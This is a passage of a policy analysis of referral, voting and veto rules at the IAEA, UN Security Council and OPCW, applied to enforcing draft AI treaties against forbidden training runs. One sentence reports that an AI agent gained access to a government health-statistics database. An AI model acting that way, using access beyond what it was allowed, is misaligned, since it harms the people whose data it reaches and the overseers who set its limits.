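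In each of the last two columns of the table, three members ignore the evidence. If they always vote to protect an ally, the chance of referring a guilty party falls from 95 to 72 per cent when a referral needs eight votes, and from 72 to 25 per cent when it needs ten. If they always vote against an enemy, the chance of referring an innocent party rises from 5 to 28 per cent at eight votes, but only from 0.4 to 4 per cent at ten. A high threshold therefore protects against hostile members but makes it easier for loyal allies to block a referral. Whether to adopt one depends on which kind of member the drafters expect more of, and a council that included both the United States and China would probably have many of both.

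Under the Board's own rule, which requires a majority of those voting, allies do less to prevent a referral by abstaining than by voting no. If the three allies abstained, the council would refer a guilty party 88 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent if they voted no. If a referral required the votes of eight of all 15 members, abstaining would have the same effect as voting no.

### What independence assumes

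Like repeated checks on a data centre, the members' judgements add much to one another only if they are independent, and they seldom are, because council members all read the same staff report. A high threshold protects the accused from mistakes that members make separately, but if the report rests on a faulty meter, all 15 may make the same mistake. In the extreme case, every member copies a single analysis that is right 70 per cent of the time. The council then refers 70 per cent of guilty parties and 30 per cent of innocent ones, whether the rule requires eight votes or 15.

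Members can reduce this risk by checking the evidence in different ways. In the Syrian case, the United States was the first to claim that the building was a reactor. Hibbs reports that the Director General, Yukiya Amano, looked for support in publicly available data before he accepted the claim. A council would reduce the risk further if each member had its own analysts, but few governments could analyse a suspected training run by themselves. If 20 governments relied on the same American or Chinese analysis, their votes would be much weaker evidence than 20 separate judgements.

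### Voting strategically under unanimity

The model also assumes that members vote for what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why a rational juror might not. A vote affects the result only when the other votes leave it undecided, which under a unanimity rule happens only if everyone else votes to convict.

When referral requires all 15 council members to vote yes, a member's vote affects the outcome only if the other 14 vote yes. Suppose one member's own evidence suggests that the accused is innocent. If the other 14 all vote yes, and do so honestly, the odds of guilt are about 60,000 to 1 even after counting that member's evidence (assuming even odds at the start). The member can therefore reasonably vote yes despite privately thinking no. But the other members can reason the same way, which makes their yes votes weaker evidence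 of guilt. In equilibrium, when no member can do better by changing strategy, members whose evidence suggests innocence vote yes some of the time.

The effect is large for the council of 15. If half of the accused are guilty and members consider the two kinds of error equally bad, a member who privately thinks the accused innocent votes yes 86 per cent of the time under unanimity. The council then refers 52 per cent of guilty parties and 21 per cent of innocent ones. Under a simple majority, the same members have no reason to vote against their own judgement, and the council refers 95 per cent of guilty parties and 5 per cent of innocent ones. Unanimity, which is meant to protect the innocent, therefore produces more of both kinds of error than a simple majority.

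Requiring ten votes out of 15 causes a milder version of this problem. Strategic members would refer 86 per cent of guilty parties and 5.6 per cent of innocent ones, compared with 72 per cent and 0.4 per cent if they voted honestly, so almost all the extra protection disappears. Members who thought false referrals much worse than missed violations would be more cautious. If they wanted to be 90 per cent sure before referring anyone, a council that required unanimity would refer 0.5 per cent of innocent parties but only 13 per cent of guilty ones.

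People seem to vote this way at least sometimes. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that many volunteers under a unanimity rule voted to convict against their own private evidence. Unlike diplomats, those volunteers had no allies to protect. Diplomats can also share evidence before they vote, while jurors in the basic model have to infer it from each other's votes. A government that joins a consensus it privately doubts is more likely to be avoiding isolation than calculating whether its vote is decisive. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result is a good reason to doubt that unanimous decisions are always the most reliable, but the exact percentages would not apply to a real council.

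### How high to set the threshold

A high threshold makes it harder to use a referral as a weapon. Before the September 2026 vote, Iran's ambassador called the draft resolution "a political tool" and said that adopting it would be an abuse of process (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Iran also argued that the June 2025 finding had served as cover for the Israeli attack a day later, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The timing does not prove that the sponsors intended this, but it shows that a finding can have consequences that the council never voted for. In AI there would also be a commercial motive for misusing referrals, because one that stopped a company's training run for two months could be worth billions to its competitors.

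Broad support may also make a decision more legitimate. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reports that Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually". Hibbs traces this objection back at least to the 2005 finding on Iran, after which Western members have tended to set aside the Board's tradition of consensus and discount abstentions to get a result. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman as saying that roughly a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. His figure was right, since 11 members voted no or abstained.

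A larger majority probably would not have persuaded Iran, though. Iran rejected the finding, which 19 members supported, in much the same terms as the referral, which 23 supported. Legitimacy matters more to the governments that have to carry out sanctions, and they may be reluctant to enforce a decision that half the council did not support. This is a reason to want votes from the states that could cut off trade or withhold chips, and counting members does not guarantee those votes.

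The case against a high threshold is that it gives too much power to governments that want to avoid taking sides. If a referral needs 24 of 35 votes, any 12 members can block it by abstaining. Several of them may have no view on the evidence and only want to protect their trade with the accused. Hibbs describes such calculations becoming more common on the Board. For more than three decades the two superpowers kept their client states in line, but many members now have independent aims. An AI council would have many such members from the start.

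A low threshold doesn't ensure speed either. The Board took 454 days to report the finding of June 2025, although it never needed more than a majority of those voting. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four main sponsors say the Board could have reported it at its meetings in June, September and November 2025, and March and June 2026, but wanted to give Iran time to change course. Governments chose to wait, so a lower threshold would not have prevented the delay.

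The sponsors also called the report a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute. If they are right, the Board should not have needed a second vote on whether to make it. Under a two-thirds rule, the resolution would have failed by one vote and left the Board in breach of its own Statute, even though 23 members wanted to comply. Drafters who want a finding to lead to a referral should therefore require only one vote, on the finding, and set a deadline for the report. Those who want room for bargaining should make referral explicitly optional.

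A reversed default could combine the two. After a finding, the report would go to the outside authority within, say, a week unless 18 of the 35 members voted to hold it back. The council could still give a cooperative state more time, but the governments that wanted to wait would have to gather the votes and record their names. The Board might well have used such a power in June 2025, when its members broadly agreed to wait. Doing so would have been harder by September 2026, when only three governments voted against the referral.

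The Board can meet on 72 hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, so it could in principle decide a case within days. But once the Board has rejected a proposal, it may not reconsider it for four months unless two thirds of those voting agree. Sponsors therefore have good reason to wait until they are sure of winning. Under such a rule, one lost vote in a dispute over a six-week training run could delay the next attempt until long after the run had finished.

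## What the receiving authority can do

The Security Council has no duty to act on a case that the IAEA refers to it. It may hold a meeting, issue a statement, make a demand or impose sanctions, and the votes required depend on which it chooses. Any nine of the fifteen members can put a case on the agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. A statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all fifteen. A binding demand or a sanction needs nine votes and no veto.

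To use its strongest powers, the UN Security Council must first determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then make provisional demands (Article 40), order measures such as trade bans and asset freezes (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42). A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on these measures. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself.

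### Five nuclear referrals

| Referral | Russia and China on the IAEA's Board | First step by the Council | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | Russia for, China against | Resolution in May 1993 asking it to honour its safeguards agreement | None until its nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Libya, March 2004 | Joined the consensus | Statement in April 2004 welcoming its disarmament | None |
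| Iran, February 2006 | Both for | Statement in March 2006 asking it to suspend enrichment | December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | Both against | Closed briefing in July 2011 | None |
| Iran, September 2026 | Both against | Meeting on 27 October 2026 | No new ones by mid-November |

Libya had already agreed to disarm when it was referred "for information purposes only", so the Security Council had little to do beyond approving. Of the other four referrals, only Iran's in 2006 led to sanctions within a year, and it was the only one that both Russia and China had supported. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the two governments' votes on the IAEA Board were a good guide to what they would allow in the Security Council.

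In 2006 the Council gradually increased the pressure on Iran. In March it issued a non-binding statement. On 31 July, 177 days after the referral, it adopted Resolution 1696, which legally required Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran did not comply, and on 23 December the Council banned sensitive nuclear transfers to Iran and froze some Iranian assets. These first sanctions came 455 days after the Board's finding of September 2005. In Iran's second case, the referral alone took the Board 454 days.

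The IAEA Board made its second finding of non-compliance against Iran in its resolution of 12 June 2025, which "finds" Iran in non-compliance. The resolution of 10 June 2026 only "recalls" that finding. The UK government statement on behalf of the sponsors also places the finding in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the second finding to June 2026, which would cut the Board's delay to 91 days. IntelliNews also describes both resolutions as containing findings.

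The Council's 2006 sanctions did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. Iran was running one group of 164 centrifuges that spring and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. It accepted strict limits only in 2015, after the United States and Europe imposed much harsher sanctions on its banks and oil exports. The Council had helped justify some of those sanctions, since European governments cited its 2010 resolution when they went beyond it. Even a united Council therefore took nine years to get a settlement, and it needed help from sanctions it had not imposed.

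### What happened after the 2026 referral

Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to verify nuclear material* (2026) reports that the Council voted 11 to 2 on 27 October 2026 to adopt the agenda, with Russia and China opposed to holding the discussion and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Council that Iran was withholding access even to most of the facilities that had not been attacked, with the exception of the Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador replied that the Council was criticising the victim and shielding the aggressor, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. Neither account mentions any decision beyond the vote on the agenda.

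Grossi's staff then tried a softer approach, suggesting "incremental steps" by which inspectors could return in a report on 13 November (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Six days later, ten weeks after the referral, the four main sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

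The Council needed 25 weeks to make a binding demand in 2006, so ten weeks is a short time. But there is little reason to expect one now, because two permanent members deny that the referral was lawful. Iran's foreign ministry also asked why Western governments wanted another referral if, as they claimed, the old Council resolutions were already back in force. This is a good question, because on the Western view Iran was already under a binding order to suspend enrichment and cooperate with inspectors, and the Council was already receiving Grossi's reports. The sponsors' best answer is that the Statute required the Board to report its finding, whether or not the report would change anything.

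### How snapback got round the veto

The old resolutions came back through a procedure called snapback. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the Council agreed in Resolution 2231 to end its sanctions. The negotiators wanted a way to restore them if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution to do so. They therefore made restoration the default:

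1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions from returning. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the resolution passes, nothing changes. It needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If it fails, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are up.

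Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran, because the only resolution left to veto was the one that would have kept sanctions from returning. Britain, France or the United States could each bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. This is a red-light rule, under which sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to stop them, and it is much stronger because any one permanent member can block that vote.

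Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran from returning. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution was five votes short, so the vetoes made no difference. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 to allow more time for talks. Pakistan's representative supported the extension, according to the United Nations record, but it failed too, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

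Russia and China say the sanctions never came back, because the three European governments had no right to give notice. In the debate, Russia called the three "chronic violators" of both the deal and the resolution. Britain replied that the resolution required only a participant's notification.

Britain has the stronger argument on the wording, under which only what the notifying state "believes" matters, but Russia has the stronger case under the old legal principle that a party that breaks an agreement loses the right to enforce it. The United States left the deal in 2018 while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was complying. In 2023 the three European governments kept some sanctions they had promised to lift. They answered, correctly, that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. Resolution 2231 does not settle whether a state in breach can still give notice, and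 no court has ruled on the question.

The procedure was never entirely automatic. In August 2020 the United States gave notice, claiming that the resolution still named it as a participant although it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disputed its right to do so, the Council's president took no action, and almost no other country treated the sanctions as restored. But most of the Council accepted the 2025 notice, and the European Union reimposed its own sanctions.

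### Sanctions without monitors

Snapback restored the ban on sensitive trade, but someone still had to watch for violations. The Council had given that work to a committee of its members, helped by a panel of experts. The committee decides by consensus, and the panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it. The committee and the panel therefore both needed the cooperation of Russia and China, which regarded them as illegal.

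On 17 September 2026, eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the panel for another year. Eleven members voted in favour. Russia argued that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The veto changed little because the panel had never started work. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) cites diplomats who said the two governments had rejected all eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed in April. The committee could not act either, because it had no chair.

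The American representative said that the panel would have exposed banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. She had Russia in mind, and her government later told the General Assembly that Russia had sent fighter aircraft to Iran. If she was right, Russia used its veto to block an investigation of itself. Russia denies that the sanctions exist, so it would not regard the transfers as violations.

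The National reports that the United States now wants a group of willing governments to take over the monitoring. Eleven governments set a precedent by forming their own team after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* describes a similar team as one possibility for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but countries outside it have no duty to answer its questions and may see it as a tool of its members.

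Treaty drafters who want to copy snapback should therefore give the monitors a mandate that lasts as long as the sanctions, with a budget and a way of appointing staff that nobody can block. They would also have to get the United States and China to agree in advance to penalties that might fall on themselves, which would be harder. In 2015 Russia and China had already voted for the sanctions that snapback would restore, and the target was a third country, but AI has no such sanctions already in place. Snapback would also be too slow to stop a training run. Even if a state gave notice on the first day of a six-week run, the sanctions would return with only 12 days left.

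### Syria's chemical weapons

In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons and decided that it would impose measures if Syria disobeyed. But imposing them would require a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

In August 2015 the members unanimously set up the joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to find the culprits. It later blamed Syrian government forces for chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for mustard gas attacks. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. On 24 October Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation, two days before the investigators reported that the Syrian government had released sarin at Khan Shaykhun, where more than 80 people died. On 16 and 17 November Russia vetoed two more attempts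 to extend the investigation, and it closed.

Russia said that the investigators' methods were poor, partly because they had not visited Khan Shaykhun. The objection had some merit as a criticism of the evidence, but it was a weak reason to close the investigation, since the investigators could have answered it by visiting the site. A body that gathers evidence is safer if its mandate doesn't depend on the authority that receives the evidence. This is why it mattered that OPCW members could later vote, without any veto, to have the OPCW's own staff name those responsible.

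Those members could also impose a penalty. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites it had used in the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did not do so. On 21 April 2021, four years after the attacks, the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. The penalty hardly affected Syria's government, which kept its undeclared weapons until it fell in December 2024.

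Syria's nuclear case moved even more slowly. The Council did nothing after the 2011 referral, and for years Syria kept refusing the IAEA access to three sites that the agency suspected were linked to the bombed reactor. Assad's government let inspectors take samples there in 2024, and in 2025 the agency reported finding particles of processed uranium in the samples from one site. The government that replaced Assad's gave inspectors wider access. The referral may have helped keep the question open, but inspectors didn't get samples from the sites until 13 years later.

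### Acting without the Council

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. The Assembly's 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution lets it recommend collective measures, even force, when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. It also debates every veto within ten working days, under a rule it adopted in April 2022. But states can ignore its recommendations. In March 2022, 141 members voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and Russia did not withdraw.

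The Assembly has been more effective at gathering evidence. In December 2016, with the Council divided, it created a body to collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria, which national prosecutors have since used. The Assembly could create a similar body for AI incidents if enough governments wanted one. But in November, 57 states voted against a draft that merely supported the UN's two AI discussion bodies, which suggests that even this would be difficult.

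An organisation can penalise a member without going through the Council, as happened with Syria's suspension. Such penalties work only on a state that values its membership. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board stopped most technical aid to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the agency. An AI treaty might do better if membership brought something valuable, such as access to advanced chips. A state that made its own chips would have less to lose, and the United States and China are closest to that position.

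Sanctions by a coalition can hurt far more than the Council's own. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that favours diplomacy, attributes much of Iran's isolation after 2006 to American measures that also deterred companies in other countries from trading with Iran. It cites a World Bank finding that Iran's non-oil economy barely grew between 2012 and 2015. Russia and China have no veto over such measures.

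The harm to civilians is a serious objection, even though NIAC has an interest in stressing it. Human Rights Watch found that fear of American penalties among banks and companies obstructed imports of medicine, even though medicine was legally exempt. Controls on AI chips would be easier to target, since hospitals and households rarely buy H100s in large quantities. The United States and a few allies control the design of those chips and the machines that make them, so a coalition could slow many countries' training runs by refusing to sell, though it could do little against the United States. China has also had years to prepare, because Washington began restricting its chip purchases in 2022.

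Finally, a state can act alone, by sabotage or bombing. The MIRI draft would permit this among its own parties, but the UN Charter allows force without the Council's approval only in self-defence against an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council unanimously condemned it, and the United States voted in favour. Iraq then tried to enrich uranium in secret plants, which inspectors found only after the 1991 Gulf War.

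The attacks on Iran in June 2025 had a similar drawback. They damaged the enrichment plants, but the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety and has since been unable to check Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. War resumed in February 2026, and in October President Trump was again threatening strikes. An attack on a data centre could similarly stop a training run but destroy the records that would show whether the run was illegal, and the operator might already have copied the model elsewhere.

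### AI at the Security Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after the Iranian referral, the Council met to discuss the safety risks of frontier AI. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation reports that France made a legal case as well as a political one. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it gives more people the expertise to attack computers or make biological and chemical weapons.

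Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the members in a briefing that AI could be a risk to all, according to the Associated Press. The warning was consistent with both men's calls for slower development earlier that month, although rules that burden smaller competitors could also benefit their companies.

The United States and China took opposite positions on the UN's role. The American warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" seems to rule out a permanent procedure for an international body to refer an American company's conduct to the Council. The United States could still veto the result, but it would have to do so in public. The warning does not rule out discussing AI incidents at the Council, and the United States had recently agreed to discuss them directly with China.

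Such a procedure might have covered an incident that had already happened. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed at a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Any UN member can bring a dispute to the Council, but Australia had no technical body to which it could first send the evidence for an independent assessment.

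The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) finds the UN Security Council poorly prepared for cases involving AI. Its members have no regular source of technical advice on AI and struggle to establish who is responsible when software causes harm. They have also done little to work out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. The paper deals mainly with AI in armed conflict. Responsibility should be easier to establish for a large training run than for a cyberattack, because the run takes place in a particular building with a known owner, but a threat to the peace would be harder to establish, because a half-trained model has not yet harmed anyone.

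The law gives the Council wide discretion. In 2004 it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace without naming a culprit, and in 2014 it did the same for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It could do so for an AI system if the five permanent members agreed. The Center sees no such agreement even on a small AI committee, so it recommends adapting what the Council already has, for instance by using its expert panels to monitor violations that involve AI. Russia and China, however, have been closing those panels or leaving them without staff.

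## What draft AI treaties propose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published two draft treaties to prevent superintelligence, and they differ most in who decides what to do about a suspected violation. The version discussed so far, by Scher and colleagues, dates from November 2025 and puts the United States and China in charge. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the decisions to a council of 15 states where no state has a veto.

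The two texts ban nearly the same things, so comparing them is a good way to see how a council's design affects a case. Neither is close to adoption. The September drafters offer theirs as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement.

### Fifteen states or two

Under *Article III* of the September draft, the permanent members of the Security Council hold five of the 15 seats, and a conference of all the parties elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and ten members make a quorum. Appointing or removing the Director-General takes two thirds of the votes. A majority can open a challenge inspection, find a violation or approve the technical staff's recommendations.

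Under the November agreement, the council starts with two members, the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) adds that the council may never have more. Every "proactive" decision needs the consent of both members, and either can veto what the technical body decides. The council may invite other governments to join its debates, but they have no vote.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 agreement |
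|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | Five permanent members of the Security Council, ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for more |
| Opening a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding a violation | Majority | Consensus |
| Veto over the technical body | None | Each council member has one |
| Data on declared training runs | Stays with the technical body unless it concludes that a run broke the treaty | Goes unfiltered to the United States and China |
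| Review of a state's use of force | Majority, with a report to all parties | Consensus |

The notes to the September draft considered a treaty between the two leading powers. In a large organisation, governments have to trust an agency that its strongest member might control, whereas each side would give up less autonomy in a two-party treaty. The November agreement follows that reasoning. Its drafters expect the United States and China to have outsized influence whatever the formal rules are.

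The smaller council may well work better against a third country. If the United States and China both believed that a company elsewhere was conducting a forbidden training run, they could quickly make a finding and take it to the Security Council with two of the five veto holders already in agreement. But the third country would have little protection, because it has no vote and no court to appeal to, and the two governments judging it own its main competitors.

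Under the September draft, an inspection needs "a majority of the Executive Council", which means eight of the 15 votes. A finding of a violation needs only "a majority", and according to the notes the voting procedures follow the IAEA's, under which abstentions do not count. On that reading, six votes to five with four abstentions would be enough to find a state in violation but not to inspect it. The drafters can hardly have wanted this, since an inspection does far less harm than a finding, and changing a few words would fix it.

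An accused member of the September council can vote on its own case, but has only one vote. If the council considered an inspection in the United States, and Britain and France sided with their ally, the accuser would need eight votes from the other 12 members, which is difficult but possible. In the earlier model of a 15-member council, three loyal allies made an eight-vote rule less effective but did not defeat it.

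### From a concern to a penalty

Both texts set out the same procedure in Article XI:

1. A party that suspects another notifies it, and also tells the Director-General and the council. The suspect must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can bring it to the council and request a challenge inspection. The council can ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
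3. The council decides whether there was a violation.
4. If there was, the council can require more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

The first step, a request for an explanation, requires no vote, so it works equally well under either council. The drafters took it from the Chemical Weapons Convention, cut the time limit for a reply from ten days to five, and suggest that even five may be too long. But they set no deadline for the council's decision, so governments could take as long to judge the reply as the IAEA's Board took over Iran.

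The penalties go further than any the Board can impose, since it can't order a state to hand over centrifuges. A state that ignored an order to hand over its chips would keep them, at least for a time. Scher and colleagues give the technical body some leverage over such a state by requiring the body's approval before any AI chips change hands or cross a border. A refusal would quickly affect countries that import their chips, but the United States or China could veto it to protect itself or a friendly state.

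Neither text requires anyone to refer a case to the United Nations. *Article XII* lists an appeal to the Security Council among the measures that should normally come before a protective action, alongside trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. The commentary on Article XI notes that the chemical treaty's council takes serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and adds that an AI council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". The chemical council must do this in cases of particular gravity and urgency, but the AI draft makes it optional.

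In a case against the United States or China, the September and November proposals differ little, because the accused would veto any Security Council sanctions and the UN could at most publicize the case. A majority of the September council could refer the case to the Security Council. Under the November agreement, a joint referral would need the accused's consent, but the other power could still complain to the Security Council on its own.

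### How the accused can block its own inspection

Article X of the November agreement requires "approval by consensus of the Executive Council" for a challenge inspection. If the United States suspects a secret data centre in China, China can block the inspection by withholding its consent, and vice versa. The same seems to hold for a finding, since MIRI's summary describes the council as acting by "unanimous consensus", though a lawyer might argue that a finding reacts to events and so is not a "proactive" decision, a word the agreement leaves undefined. The summary also suggests that the council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, but the council has two members, and neither is neutral when one accuses the other.

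Both drafts cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for their challenge inspections, but they omit its red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the suspected party finds enough votes to block it. The September draft instead requires the accusing party to win eight votes for an inspection, and the November agreement requires it to win the suspected party's own vote.

An accused council member can also use its veto to stop the council from calling for an inspection, so it never has to refuse inspectors entry, which would be the easiest violation to prove.

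Large declared runs need the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors, so each country can stop the other's runs without asking the council. The veto therefore protects only undeclared sites, but these are the main reason for having challenge inspections.

The council also needs consensus to adopt the technical body's budget and appoint its Director-General. A member that disliked an investigation could leave the post vacant when the four-year term ended, much as Russia and China kept the UN panel on Iran from starting work. But consensus protects the staff in one respect, since neither power can dismiss a Director-General alone.

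Technical rules could stall in the same way. The Director-General can tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers accept it. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology by consensus. Other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the group's control lists. Under the September draft, a majority of the council could keep an emergency limit in force.

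Both drafts also contain a less visible veto. The inspected party and the accuser must each approve the inspectors, who come from lists that the technical body maintains in advance, so a state under suspicion could object to every name. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by letting states reject inspectors when they receive the list, but not after they have notice of an inspection. The AI drafts need the same rule, whichever council they use.

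### Spies and shared data

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues requires the United States and China each to run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services, rather than relying on the council alone. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Neither country may interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation, or deliberately hide activities from them. The agreement also protects informants from retaliation and promises them asylum.

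These provisions would greatly help detection. They would also avoid a problem at the IAEA, where staff may soften a report before governments see it. If the United States and China both hold the raw data, a cautious official cannot withhold an awkward reading from them. But governments outside the council would depend on what those two chose to share.

The technical body's duty to hand over all inspection results also conflicts somewhat with another clause in the same article, which requires inspectors to pass on only information pertinent to the agreement. If an inspector saw part of a military system in an American data centre, the inspector would have to keep it from the council, but the technical body would have to give all inspection results to China. The drafters would need to say which duty prevails, or inspected states will assume it is the one that is worse for them.

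Whether intelligence can replace inspections depends on how small a site the spies can find. The notes to the November agreement estimate that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden site with a tenth of that capacity, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

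An informant, a smuggling investigation or missing sales records might still expose an undeclared site, but such evidence usually leaves doubt. The shared data would not resolve that doubt, because the technical body has no meters at an undeclared site. An inspection is the obvious way to resolve it, but the accused can block one.

Even with better intelligence, the American and Chinese governments would reach separate conclusions, and no third party would be able to issue a finding on which was right.

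Consensus has worked before in arms control between two powers. The commission that oversaw START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, decided by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues record that the two sides resolved their disputes there or through diplomats. Each side wanted the treaty to survive and could close its own sites to inspectors if the other did. Reciprocity might also restrain the United States and China, but it failed under New START once the war in Ukraine had made Russia less interested in cooperating.

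If one side stops complying with a treaty, the other can normally withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest existing parallel to an agreement of this kind, and notes that either party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar right in 2019 to leave the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations.

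The November agreement makes withdrawal much harder. A state has to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its larger clusters of AI chips. Without this rule, a state could leave and start building a superintelligence the next day. But the rule applies equally to a state that leaves because its rival cheated. If China blocked an inspection and the United States withdrew in protest, the United States would have to give up its larger clusters while China kept its own. No American government would do that, so the agreement would probably collapse.

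### Force by a single state

The other answer to a blocked inspection is Article XII, which is nearly identical in both texts. It lets a single party take protective actions, up to air strikes, without a prior vote if there is credible evidence that a state is trying to develop superintelligence.

The drafters allow force only as a last resort, except in emergencies. The state using it must limit harm to civilians and publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other parties, presumably including the one under attack, agree not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

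Three arguments favour including a procedure for military strikes in a treaty. States will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025, and an agreed procedure might limit what they do. A government that knows its data centre could be bombed may decide not to start a forbidden training run. And if the drafters are right about superintelligence, even a dangerous strike could be less risky than allowing its development.

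The first argument is the weakest, because writing a practice down may also make it more common. It could give a government a legal justification for an attack it would otherwise have hesitated over. That justification would be weak, because the drafts rely on the UN Charter's right of self-defence and a training run isn't an armed attack. Under its Article 103, the Charter also takes priority over any conflicting treaty. Article XII applies even to states outside the agreement, which would not have consented to it.

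Deterrence is a more serious argument, but it works best against weak states. The 2015 nuclear deal confined Iran's working centrifuges to two sites, and Israel and the United States struck both in 2025. The notes to the September draft cite this as evidence that gathering equipment in a few places makes it easier to stop a state that breaks out of an agreement. A government that had to declare its own data centres might see the declaration as a list of targets. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to regard a strike on its territory as "measured" because of a clause it signed years earlier.

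The halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind may last for decades, so the risk of a mistaken attack would add up. Nobody knows the yearly risk, but if it were only 1 per cent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in 30 years would be 26 per cent. Most such attacks would presumably be cyber operations rather than air strikes, and most would not lead to war between nuclear powers.

Someone who shares the drafters' view of superintelligence could consider that justified, since they regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. But the same view gives at least as much reason to let inspectors into a suspected site without the suspect's consent, which would be far safer than bombing it. An innocent government might block an inspection to protect a military secret, and its rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and using force. The veto therefore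 makes the use of force, the most dangerous part of the agreement, more likely.

The review of protective actions has the same defect. After an attack, the council decides whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. The November agreement again requires consensus for this decision, so if the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, it could block a finding against itself. The September council could condemn the attack by majority and would have to report to all the parties. In a conflict between the two main powers, Article XII therefore bypasses the November council both before and after an attack.

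### Inspecting without consent

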